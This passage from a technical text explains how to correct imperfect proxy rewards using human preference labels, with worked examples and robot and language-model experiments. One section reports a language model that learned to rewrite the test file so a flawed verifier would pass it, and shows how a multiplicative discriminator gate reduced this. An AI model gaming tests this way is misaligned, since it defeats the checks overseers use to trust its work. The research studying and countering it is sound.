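A correction that takes the proxy's value p as an input can rescale the proxy nonlinearly, for example so that progress beyond a certain point adds no more reward. It can also reproduce a product mp by learning (m − 1)p. The proxy is usually a function of the state and action, so this input often contains no new information, but with it the network doesn't have to reconstruct the proxy.

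In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the proxy's sign. A robot trained on the reversed proxy alone failed, while one trained on the corrected reward reached a 100% success rate. They explain that the correction learned to associate low proxy values with preferred behaviour. This was possible partly because the proxy's values were small enough for the bounded correction to offset. The test kept the extra input throughout, so it doesn't show how much that input helped. If a fast drive and a slow one have the same proxy value, the correction still needs speed as an input to distinguish them.

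### Teaching a missing feature

Sometimes no available input represents what the proxy overlooks in a usable way. Many robots have a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If none of these features measures the distance to a laptop, no choice of weights will teach a robot arm to keep a coffee cup away from it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, add the feature itself:

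$$r(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s) + \theta_{\text{new}}\,\phi_{\text{new}}(s)$$

where the φ are features and the θ are their weights. The method has four steps:

1. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop. The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push, and a low estimate indicates that a feature is missing.
2. The person provides several *feature traces*. In each one, they guide the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak.
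3. A small neural network learns the feature. Its value should fall along each trace, so every pair of states in a trace provides a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average length, gives 741 of them. The network fits these with a Bradley–Terry model of the feature's value instead of the reward. Further pairs encourage all traces to start at about the same value and end at about the same value.
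4. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

In Bobu and colleagues' implementation, the last step changes only the new weight, so the old reward stays fixed like any other proxy. The traces can't set this weight, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls them a purely supplementary form of feedback. An engineer in the yard could use traces to teach how intrusively the car passes people, with a pass in front of someone counting as more intrusive than a pass behind, and then use preference labels to set a single weight.

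Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm, in three tasks that each had one missing feature. They compared it with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations and also received the known features. On 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, the reward with the taught feature was closer to the true reward at every amount of data. The largest comparison gave the method ten traces and the network ten demonstrations. The comparison network did not improve consistently with more demonstrations.

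Twelve volunteers then taught the same features in a simulator. Rewards built on their features also beat the network trained on demonstrations, even though an expert had given those demonstrations on the real arm. But experts still supplied the pushes that set the weights, the experimenters told the volunteers which features to teach, and all the volunteers had technical backgrounds.

These experiments compare traces with demonstrations, so they don't measure how many preference labels a taught feature saves. Traces suit quantities that change gradually. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find hard constraints cumbersome to teach, and something as abstract as comfort may be impossible to trace. Because the 27 raw inputs were accidentally correlated, the researchers had to train each feature on positions alone or orientations alone. The reward can't express that speed matters only near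 people unless someone teaches that combination as a feature, because the reward is a weighted sum. A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn from demonstrations. In it, the person teaches each feature separately before teaching the combined reward.

### Sums and products in language-model training

The most direct comparisons of sums and products come from experiments on language models. They combine rewards that the researchers already had or could train on thousands of examples. None of them learns a correction from sparse labels, so they are evidence only about its form.

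*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) multiplies a verifier's score by a discriminator's. The verifier gives an answer 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. The discriminator is a second language model that estimates the probability D that an answer came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the model being trained. It keeps learning as that model changes. The paper compares the product of the two scores with their sum on two tasks.

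The form of the correction made little difference in bug fixing. The demonstrations were human repairs, which usually change only a few tokens, and the discriminator gave higher scores to smaller edits. With either form, the model learned to fix programs without rewriting them.

In the second task, countdown code, the model must write a program that solves an arithmetic puzzle and return it with an unchanged test file, but the verifier runs whichever test file the model returns. A model trained on the verifier alone learned to rewrite the test. With the product, hacking fell to 1% of answers, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. The sum did much worse, because a hacked answer still earned the verifier's point after the discriminator had flagged it.

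A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the discriminator scores honest answers 0.5 and hacked ones 0, and the model solves 20% of puzzles honestly. Under the sum, an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average and a hack earns 1. Under the product, they earn 0.1 and 0. With these scores, the sum would favour honest attempts only if the model solved more than half of the puzzles honestly.

The factor must also stay positive. Damani and colleagues show that the expected reward equals the share of correct answers times the average factor among them. If that average is negative, wrong answers get more reward than correct ones on average. With log D as the factor, a correct answer with D = 0.5 would get a reward of −0.69 and a wrong answer would get 0, so they use D itself. The method still needs a moderate number of demonstrations that mostly avoid the loophole (10% of the countdown demonstrations exploited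 it), and training a model against a discriminator can be unstable.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a different danger, in which a legitimate second reward crowds out the main one. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer, R_P, and another for using fewer than 200 tokens, R_A. Their gated reward is

$$r = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

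With λ = 1, the reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@4, the share of problems it solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward in training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
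| The smaller of the two | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 |

An answer of nine tokens is just a guess. The gate kept most of the accuracy while shortening the answers by 44%. A small weight on brevity didn't help because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, its reward is 2.65 standard deviations above the average whether brevity is worth 0.1 points or a full point.

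The fourth row shows that not every product works as a gate. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, the smaller of the two is their product, and it did as badly as the sum. It gives a correct but long solution zero reward, so training doesn't reinforce reasoning that the model can't yet fit into 200 tokens. The gate that worked gives such a solution half its reward. On countdown code, the gate must remove nearly all the reward for a recognised hack, because leaving half a point would preserve much of the incentive to hack. The factor should therefore be close to zero for behaviour that invalidates the score, and well above zero when the correction only expresses a preference.

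Li, Woo and colleagues also found that the gate preserved accuracy in programming, where the second reward was for speed. However, they designed the second rewards for the experiments, and their proofs cover a simplified problem with two yes-or-no rewards. The method also needs one reward that should take priority. They train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, but that reward may not match what people want.

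A smooth factor can replace the yes-or-no test for length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ the average length in its group. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 46.9% with 8,582 tokens per answer. Ordinary training gave 44.7% with 12,540. When they added a length penalty instead, accuracy suffered at every weight they tried.

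Their chat experiments are closer to correcting a proxy, because the task reward was a learned reward model that scored long answers too highly. They first passed its score through a logistic function, which avoids the problem with negative proxies by keeping the score between 0 and 1. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. With the factor, the score reached 92.8 and the length hardly changed. They also tried a penalty that applies only above a threshold score. For yes-or-no rewards this equals a product, but with graded scores every threshold they tried gave worse results than ordinary training and made the answers too short.

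An engineer with several secondary rewards can put a sum inside a gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, recommends

$$r = r_{\text{goal}} + \text{gate}(r_{\text{goal}})\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots)$$

where the gate is near zero for wrong answers. For a search agent, the secondary rewards covered matters such as cost and redundant searches. Under a plain sum they could pay out on wrong answers, and the gate stopped this. They can still buy each other off inside the brackets.

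### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a sum of rewards

Developers often train a language model on a new reward while penalising it for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the base model's. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) interprets this training as adding the new reward to one already implicit in the base model. In this interpretation, the implicit reward is the proxy and the new reward is the correction.

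The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice of an output y. If the base policy is π₀, the policy that best balances the new reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r_{\text{new}}(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose the base policy itself chooses outputs in proportion to exp(r₀(y)/β) for some reward r₀. Substituting this gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{(r_0(y) + r_{\text{new}}(y))/\beta}$$

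which is the policy that the same kind of training would produce from the sum r₀ + r_new. If the base policy chooses one output nine times as often as another, its implicit reward favours the first by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The new reward has to exceed that lead to reverse the preference. And if the base policy never produces an output, no finite new reward can make it appear, much as no factor can rescue a proxy of zero.

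For tasks with many steps, Wang and colleagues assume that the base policy is optimal for its implicit reward, with randomness that matches β. In experiments where these assumptions failed, they fine-tuned simulated robots on an added reward and measured the total of the old and new rewards. With a KL penalty, the total fell from 5,134 to 3,864 for a hopping robot and from 4,875 to 4,019 for a four-legged one. Training directly on the explicit sum gave 5,143 and 6,185, respectively. For the four-legged robot, giving the implicit reward its own weight, a hundred times larger, raised the total to 5,568. On a third robot, the KL penalty came close to the explicit sum.

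For language models, the interpretation requires treating human text as if people had chosen it in proportion to such an exponentiated reward. This is a strong assumption, because common text is not always good. The implicit reward can also be too weak to matter. In Damani and colleagues' countdown experiment, KL penalties with β up to 0.01 left the hacking rate above 96%. They note that a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so a penalty on token probabilities barely separates the two. If the base model hacked in 10% of its answers, as the demonstrations did, its implicit preference for honesty would add only about 0.02 points to the sum at β = 0.01, while the flawed verifier gives a full point for a hack.

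## Fitting the correction to preferences or to sparse true rewards

Fitting changes only the correction, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights of a pre-trained reward. When the reward is the sum of a proxy p and a correction g, fitting g is an ordinary regression if the labels are numbers and a logistic regression if they are preferences.

### Regression on measured rewards

Suppose an inspector rates single seconds of a drive in the yard. The target for the correction is then the rating y minus the proxy, and the fit minimises

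$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - p_i - g_i\bigr)^2$$

If the inspector gives −0.8 to a second at 20 metres per second, where the proxy gives −0.1, the target is −0.7.

Often the inspector can only score a whole drive. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, fit a reward for each step by making the steps add up to the episode's total. With a proxy, the corrections along the drive must instead add up to the gap between the measured total Y and the proxy's total:

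$$\sum_{\text{drives}} \Bigl(Y - \sum_t p_t - \sum_t g_t\Bigr)^2$$

The fast drive has a true return of 6 and a proxy return of 9.5, so its five seconds of corrections must sum to −3.5. Subtracting 0.7 every second would work, and so would subtracting all 3.5 in the last second. Ren and colleagues point out that the problem is ill-posed because there are far fewer totals than steps. Their method predicts each total from a random subset of the steps, scaled up to the full length. They prove this is equivalent to penalising variation among the step rewards within an episode. With single-step subsets, the method divides the total evenly, and the penalty weakens as the subsets grow.

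Dividing the gap evenly happens to be right for the fast drive. But if a car spends two seconds at 20 metres per second and 12 seconds at 5, the gap is −1.4, and dividing it evenly subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every second, including the slow ones. Restricting g to depend only on whether the car exceeds 10 metres per second avoids this. The two drives then give the equations 5g = −3.5 and 2g = −1.4, and both yield −0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) treats the general case the same way, using least squares on how often each state and action occurred.

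Some ambiguity remains no matter how many drives the inspector scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds would determine about a reward function. Even if we knew the exact total reward for every possible episode, the reward function could still differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the start and the end. For example, a correction could give the car 2 points for entering the middle of the yard and take them back when it leaves. This does no harm to the final result, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best.

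### Logistic regression on preferences

For preference labels, let p(A) and g(A) be totals over a behaviour A. If the labeller prefers A to B, the loss for that label is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(p(A) - p(B) + g(A) - g(B)\bigr)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answer. The sum over all labels is the *cross-entropy*, and the fit minimises it over the parameters of g alone. An alternative is a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred behaviour leads by a fixed margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes standard reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The proxy adds a known offset to each difference. Each label pushes g(A) up and g(B) down in proportion to the probability that the model gave to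 the wrong answer, so pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect.

Suppose the correction subtracts θ points for each second above 10 metres per second. The slow drive then scores 5θ − 1.5 points more than the fast one. If 88% of labels favour the slow drive, the best fit makes this difference 2 points, so θ is 0.7, the true value. If every label favours the slow drive, no finite θ is best, because a larger penalty always makes the labels more probable. With only ten labels, this happens 28% of the time even if the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

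The fit therefore estimates how much better one behaviour is than another from how often labellers choose the worse one. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons reveal the differences in return, whereas noiseless ones reveal only the order of the returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* why the order may not be enough. In their example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average only if the prize exceeds 10, but noiseless labels rank the three outcomes in the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11.

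Noise in the labels solves this problem in theory but hardly in practice. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the safe outcome to a prize of 9 about once in 8,000 answers, and to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. A small number of labels can't detect that difference, but a proxy whose rewards are roughly the right sizes supplies the missing information.

### Shrinkage as trust in the proxy

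Cao and colleagues derive the shrinkage penalty from a belief about the true reward before any labels arrive. At each step, let this belief be a Gaussian distribution centred on the proxy, with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the most probable reward after seeing the labels maximises

$$\ln \Pr(\text{labels} \mid r) + \ln \Pr(r)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The second is −(r − p)²/(2s²) plus a constant, summed over steps, and r − p is the correction. The fit therefore minimises

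$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum g^2$$

A small s means the engineer trusts the proxy and needs strong evidence against it. In the yard, we can apply the same belief to θ, the penalty per second of speeding. The table shows the fitted θ for two sets of labels comparing the slow drive with the fast one. The true value of θ is 0.7, and the slow drive is better if θ exceeds 0.3.

| Expected size of θ (s) | Ten labels, all for the slow drive | 100 labels, 88 for the slow drive |
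|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| No shrinkage | no finite value | 0.70 |

If an engineer expects a penalty of about 0.05, the fast drive stays in first place after ten unanimous labels, but 100 labels displace it even with this much trust in the proxy. The penalty matters less as labels accumulate because the cross-entropy is a sum over labels. Many programs minimise the average instead, so they must also divide the penalty by the number of labels. Otherwise, a thousand labels will carry no more weight against the penalty than ten.

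In their experiments, Cao and colleagues used a final tanh function to keep the correction between −1 and 1, instead of a squared penalty. Within that range, nothing pulls the correction towards zero, so ten unanimous labels would push θ towards 1. No number of labels can move the correction outside the range. The squared penalty is safer than the bound when there are few labels or when the proxy may be badly wrong.

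### Scale, bounds and the missing constant

In the Bradley–Terry model, each extra point of lead multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7, but the engineer's points have no such fixed meaning. If we multiply the yard formula by ten, the fast drive leads by 15 points instead of 1.5, and under the model a labeller would choose the slow drive about once in three million answers. Cancelling the lead then takes a correction ten times as large, which makes a squared penalty a hundred times as large. The choice of units therefore implies a level of confidence that the engineer may never have intended.

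When cross-entropy is the only loss, fitting can usually set the scale of the reward freely. Knox and colleagues note that this is no longer true once the loss contains another term, such as shrinkage. The engineer can estimate one scale factor for the proxy from the pilot labels before fitting the correction, or fit both together.

Units matter even more when the correction is bounded. Cao and colleagues compare 50-step segments and keep the correction between −1 and +1 per step, so it can change the difference between two totals by at most 100. It therefore cannot reverse a proxy lead that averages more than 2 points per step. Reaching that limit would require +1 at every step of one segment and −1 at every step of the other, which is impossible if the segments pass through the same states.

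The limit applies to the average, so the correction can offset one large error with small changes at many steps. Suppose the proxy wrongly gives 10 points at a single step. Subtracting slightly more than 0.2 from each of the 50 steps fixes the ranking, but it penalises 49 steps that had no error and leaves nearly all of the faulty bonus for the policy to collect.

When Cao and colleagues rescale a proxy, they divide it by a running estimate of its standard deviation if the estimate exceeds 1, and they don't subtract the mean. The division never changes which segment the proxy ranks higher, but it makes the ranking less confident. For example, dividing by five reduces a lead of 10 points to 2.

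Shrinkage also sets the constant reward per step, which comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine, but it doesn't necessarily choose the right value. Suppose half of the labelled seconds are fast and half slow, and the labels show that the proxy's reward for a fast second is 0.7 points too high relative to a slow one. The correction with the smallest sum of squares is −0.35 for each fast second and +0.35 for each slow one. The car then earns 0.25 points for every slow second instead of losing 0.1, so it maximizes its reward by never reaching the goal.

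When Knox and colleagues tested grid tasks that end at a goal, rewards fitted to summed returns performed catastrophically unless the researchers fixed the constant. One way to fix it is to compare whole drives of different lengths, because a constant adds 15 more seconds of reward to the slow drive than to the fast one. Another is to include segments that continue past the end of an episode, where every step earns exactly zero. The engineer can also define g without a free constant, as in the formula with θ, where g is zero below 10 metres per second by construction.

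### One contradicted preference

Even with the scale and the constant settled, a preference label can leave it unclear which behaviour the proxy misjudged. Suppose the proxy gives behaviour A a total of 3 and B a total of 1, but a person prefers B. Before correction, the model assigns this preference a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 2.13. Raising B by 3 or lowering A by 3 puts B one point ahead, and either change raises the probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. But the two changes can rank other behaviours differently. If a third behaviour, C, which nobody has compared with A or B, keeps its proxy total of 2, it ranks last when B is raised and first when A is lowered.

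| Correction | A | B | C | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Raise B by 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Lower A by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Raise B and lower A by 1.5 each | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | B |

All three corrections fit the label equally well but can produce different policies. A squared penalty favours the last one, which has a penalty of 4.5 instead of 9. Whether that is the right choice depends on C. Lowering A leads to the better policy if C is a good behaviour and B is merely the less bad of two poor ones, but it leads to C even if C exploits the proxy in some other way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add terms to the loss that favour lowering A, assuming that when proxies err, they usually reward too much.

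The correction's inputs may matter more than the penalty. If A is a crossing at 20 metres per second and C is one at 18, a correction that depends smoothly on speed lowers the reward for both. If the inputs identify the exact route that A took, the correction may lower the reward for A alone.

### Noisy labels

Cao and colleagues simulated two ways that labels can contradict the true reward, which affect the fit very differently. A *stochastic* labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model and errs mostly when the two segments have similar returns. A *mistaken* labeller picks the segment with the lower return in a fixed share of comparisons, however large the difference.

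The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the first kind of error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), such noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results followed the same trend as with clean labels, but with more scatter. The paper suggests more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

Errors on obvious pairs do more damage. A wrong answer on a pair 10 points apart has a loss of 10, so the fit can distort the rewards considerably to reduce it. If a labeller answers every pair many times and gets 10% of the answers wrong, the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, whether the true gap is 0.1 or 10. The fitted rewards then still show which option in a pair is better, but not by how much.

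The table shows the success rates Cao and colleagues measured on a button-pressing task with a simulated robot arm. The first row comes from a different learning algorithm and shorter training, so it is not comparable with the other two.

| Labels | From-scratch reward model | Corrected hand-written proxy | Corrected GPT-5 proxy | Corrected proxy from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 72% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
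| 10% mistaken | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 15% mistaken | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

The proxy helps because wrong labels cannot alter it, but the correction is learned entirely from the labels. Even on this one easy task, a small increase in wrong labels halved the success rate of the best corrected reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that Bradley–Terry reward models degrade once more than 10% of labels are wrong. Automatic labelling can easily exceed that rate, and *TREND* (2025) reports error rates of up to 40% for preferences from vision-language models.

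An engineer who knows the error rate ε can adjust the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for DPO, a method that fits a language model to preferences without a separate reward model. The same algebra applies to a correction:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random errors, the adjusted loss equals the loss on clean labels. But if each pair has only one label, the adjusted loss falls without limit as the predicted lead grows, so it needs shrinkage or a bound. A simpler option is to build the error rate into the predicted probability, replacing P with (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P). The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. With ε at 10%, no single label can have a loss above 2.3.

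Human labels that contradict a benchmark's reward are not always errors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the benchmark's reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a simulated robot hand and 55% in another. The paper attributes this to noise, but random answers would contradict the reward on only about 50% of pairs, so the labellers may have been judging something other than total reward. Cao and colleagues similarly describe comparisons in a study with five volunteers where most labellers chose the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

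### Preferences based on regret

People who watch a short clip may care about where it leads as well as what happens in it. The usual model assumes that they compare only *partial returns*, the sums of rewards within the clips. Knox and colleagues criticise this assumption with an example in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the second car has lost any points so far.

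Their alternative is *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest true return available from state s onward. If actions have predictable results, a segment with total reward R has

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr)$$

The regret model puts the difference in regret into the Bradley–Terry formula, and people tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

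In the yard, the best speed under the true reward is 10 metres per second, so each metre of progress saves 0.01 points of time penalty (if the car can change speed instantly). A two-second clip at 5 metres per second loses 0.2 points but gains 10 metres, for a regret of 0.1. A two-second clip at 20 metres per second loses 1.6 points but gains 40 metres, for a regret of 1.2. The regret model predicts that 75% of answers favour the slow clip, compared with 80% under partial return, because it assumes labellers give the fast car credit for getting further.

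Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched a delivery van on a grid after learning what each event was worth in dollars. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often with training sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, and both models always produced them with the largest sets. The evidence comes from one small task with a known reward, and neither model predicted individual answers very well.

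*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge by regret but the engineer fits a reward model that assumes they judge by partial return, the model learns the *optimal advantage*. This is zero for the best action in each state and, for any other action, minus the return lost by taking it. Using it as a reward still preserves the best policies, and it speeds up training because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

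This holds only if the highest value in every state is zero, and the free constant can shift it away from zero. If the values around some loop of states add up to a positive total, the policy repeats that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the policy ends the episode, even when it should not. This account predicted the performance differences well in 1,080 training runs on small grids. Adding segments that continue past the end of an episode moved the highest values towards zero and improved the policies considerably. But Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remained.

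For a residual reward, the mismatch has a further cost. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the advantage equals r + V*(s′) − V*(s), so the fitted correction becomes

$$g = (r - p) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The extra terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't change the best policy. However, they are unrelated to the proxy's errors and appear even if the proxy is perfect. In the yard, the correction gains 0.05 points for each second at 5 metres per second and 0.2 for each second at 20. A correction that should be zero below 10 metres per second is now non-zero wherever the car moves, which undermines the assumption that it is sparse. Shrinkage will suppress some of these terms, but learning the rest will take extra labels.

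The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose suitable segments to compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that V*(start) cancels if two segments start in the same state. If both also run to the end of the episode and actions have predictable results, only the rewards remain, and the two models agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give this as a reason for labelling whole trajectories. But one answer then has to account for a long episode, which lasts 5,760 steps in their insulin-dosing task. They suspect that this difficulty caused some of the noise in their results.

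The engineer could instead fit the regret model. This requires estimating V* for every reward tried during fitting, and Knox and colleagues approximated V* using a prepared set of policies. The model also assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge from the labeller. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a preference between unfinished behaviours can reverse if the viewer imagines a worse continuation. For example, two labellers could give opposite answers about the same two seconds if only one trusts the yard car to brake in time.

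## Correcting a hand-written reward in robot learning

Cao and colleagues explain residual reward models with a car much like the one in the factory yard, but their experiments use robot arms and walking robots. They compare corrected proxies with a reward model learned from scratch, using nearly the same training procedure for both.

### PEBBLE, the from-scratch baseline

The procedure comes from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which refines the one Christiano and colleagues introduced so that it needs fewer labels. The robot begins with 10,000 steps of exploration, in which it earns more reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Without this phase, the first clips show only random movement, and people have little to judge. The robot then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains repeatedly on a store of past steps. The stored rewards go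 out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after every update.

Most of the labels in these experiments come from a *scripted labeller*, a program that prefers whichever segment has the higher true reward. With 1,400 such labels, PEBBLE did as well on three simulated running and walking tasks as SAC trained directly on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also found that one of the benchmark's rewards was flawed, because a two-legged walker trained on it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then labelled 200 pairs of segments themselves and used PEBBLE to teach the walker to use both legs. PEBBLE did not use the hand-written reward for this, although that reward was already good enough to teach the walker to walk on one leg.

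### Adding a proxy to the loop

Cao and colleagues keep the written reward and drop the exploration phase, because the proxy gives the robot something to aim for from the start. On the robot-arm tasks, training repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts for 5,000 steps. The program stores each step together with its proxy reward.
2. The program draws 50 pairs of 50-step segments from the store, and the labeller picks the better segment in each pair.
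3. The program fits the correction to the labels collected so far and leaves the proxy unchanged.
4. It recalculates the corrected reward of every stored step.
5. SAC trains the policy on the corrected rewards while the robot acts for another 5,000 steps.

The correction is an ensemble of three neural networks, each with three layers of 256 units. Each network takes the proxy's value as an extra input, and the tanh described earlier keeps its output between −1 and 1.

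Two features of the experiments make the proxies easier to correct. First, each proxy varies by at most about 2 points per step, the same range as the correction. The rescaling that Cao and colleagues built in for larger proxies therefore had no effect, and the experiments don't test a proxy too strong for the correction to outweigh. (The method has done poorly on benchmarks built around reward hacking.) Second, every episode in the simulated benchmarks lasts a fixed number of steps, 500 for the arms and 1,000 for the walking robots. Comparing equal-length segments can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, but when episodes have a fixed length, that constant doesn't affect which policy is best. It can affect the best policy in the factory yard, where the car ends the episode by reaching the goal.

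### Three sources of proxies

The hand-written proxies are simple. For an arm that has to move an object, the proxy is the negative sum of the distance from the gripper to the object and the distance from the object to its goal. For a walking robot, it is a penalty for leaning. In some arm tasks the robot gets only camera images, so the proxy can't use the object's current position. For these tasks, Cao and colleagues subtract a point whenever the gripper leaves a 20-centimetre-wide corridor that runs from the gripper's starting point to the object's starting point and then to the target.

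GPT-5 wrote the second set of proxies. Its prompt contained the environment's source code and a description of the task, but not the benchmark's reward. Cao and colleagues sampled five candidates for each task, kept the one that ran best and did not revise it.

Cao and colleagues learned the remaining proxies from demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a network to tell demonstrations apart from the robot's own behaviour and derives a reward from the network's output. They used 50 demonstrations for each task in which the robot receives the state directly. Producing this proxy takes much more training than the results suggest, because the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, and AIRL then needed a million steps of practice. They froze the reward at a point where evaluation success had already reached 100%, so a project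 that could produce this proxy might have little need to train a new policy.

### Results with scripted labels

The main comparison covers eight tasks with ten training runs each. Four are arm tasks from the simulated benchmark Meta-World, two are arm tasks learned from camera images, and two are walking tasks. Learning was faster with all three kinds of corrected proxy than with PEBBLE. On the arm tasks with direct access to the state, the GPT-5 proxies did best, followed by the distance heuristics and then the demonstration rewards.

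The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, so they would exclude two complete failures in ten. For the arm tasks, Cao and colleagues also compare the methods at the point when the fastest has reached full success in eight of its ten runs. This is a fair measure of speed, but the slower methods still have a lot to learn at that point.

On the image tasks, the GPT-5 proxies again beat the heuristic, but the demonstration proxy did best and came close to training on the true reward. Part of this advantage came from the policy reusing a network that AIRL had already trained to interpret the images, rather than from the reward itself. When Cao and colleagues gave that network to every method, the heuristic and GPT-5 proxies overtook the demonstration proxy, while PEBBLE still did badly.

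They also tested the proxy and the learned correction separately. On the button-pressing and door-unlocking tasks, policies trained on a proxy alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and with the correction they reached 100%. This worked even when the proxy measured only the distance from the gripper to the object, with no information about pressing or unlocking. On the image tasks, policies trained on the uncorrected proxies had success rates near zero. With the proxy set to zero everywhere, the method became ordinary preference learning and started out slower than PEBBLE because it had no exploration phase. The gain therefore comes from the proxy and not from another change to the procedure.

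The savings in labels are clearest when labels are scarce. The standard schedule provides 5,000 labels over 500,000 steps, far more than most people would want to give. Cao and colleagues reduced this either by asking for as few as 5 labels per session instead of 50 (about 500 in total) or by holding sessions only every 20,000 steps (about 1,250 in total). PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both cases, while the corrected heuristic and GPT-5 proxies stayed at 85% or higher. The demonstration proxy performed poorly with small batches, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its narrow coverage. It provides little information about states the demonstrations never visited, so the correction has to learn the reward there from labels.

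We can't tell from these results whether the proxy provides only a head start or also speeds up improvement. Success can't exceed 100%, so the difference between the methods disappears in either case as both approach that limit. Measuring how many labels each method needs to reach increasingly strict targets would distinguish the two possibilities.

Adding a proxy improved not only PEBBLE but also SURF, which supplements its labels with data augmentation and automatic labels, and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which uses the policy's performance to guide reward learning. One of the MRN tests used only 100 labels. However, the proxy gives only limited protection against wrong labels, as the noisy-label tests on the button-pressing task showed.

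### Labels from volunteers

Five volunteers replaced the scripted labeller on a window-opening task. They gave 20 labels every 10,000 steps, up to a total of 400. The proxy reward was again the distance from the gripper to the object. Over five runs, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often with the corrected reward than with PEBBLE.

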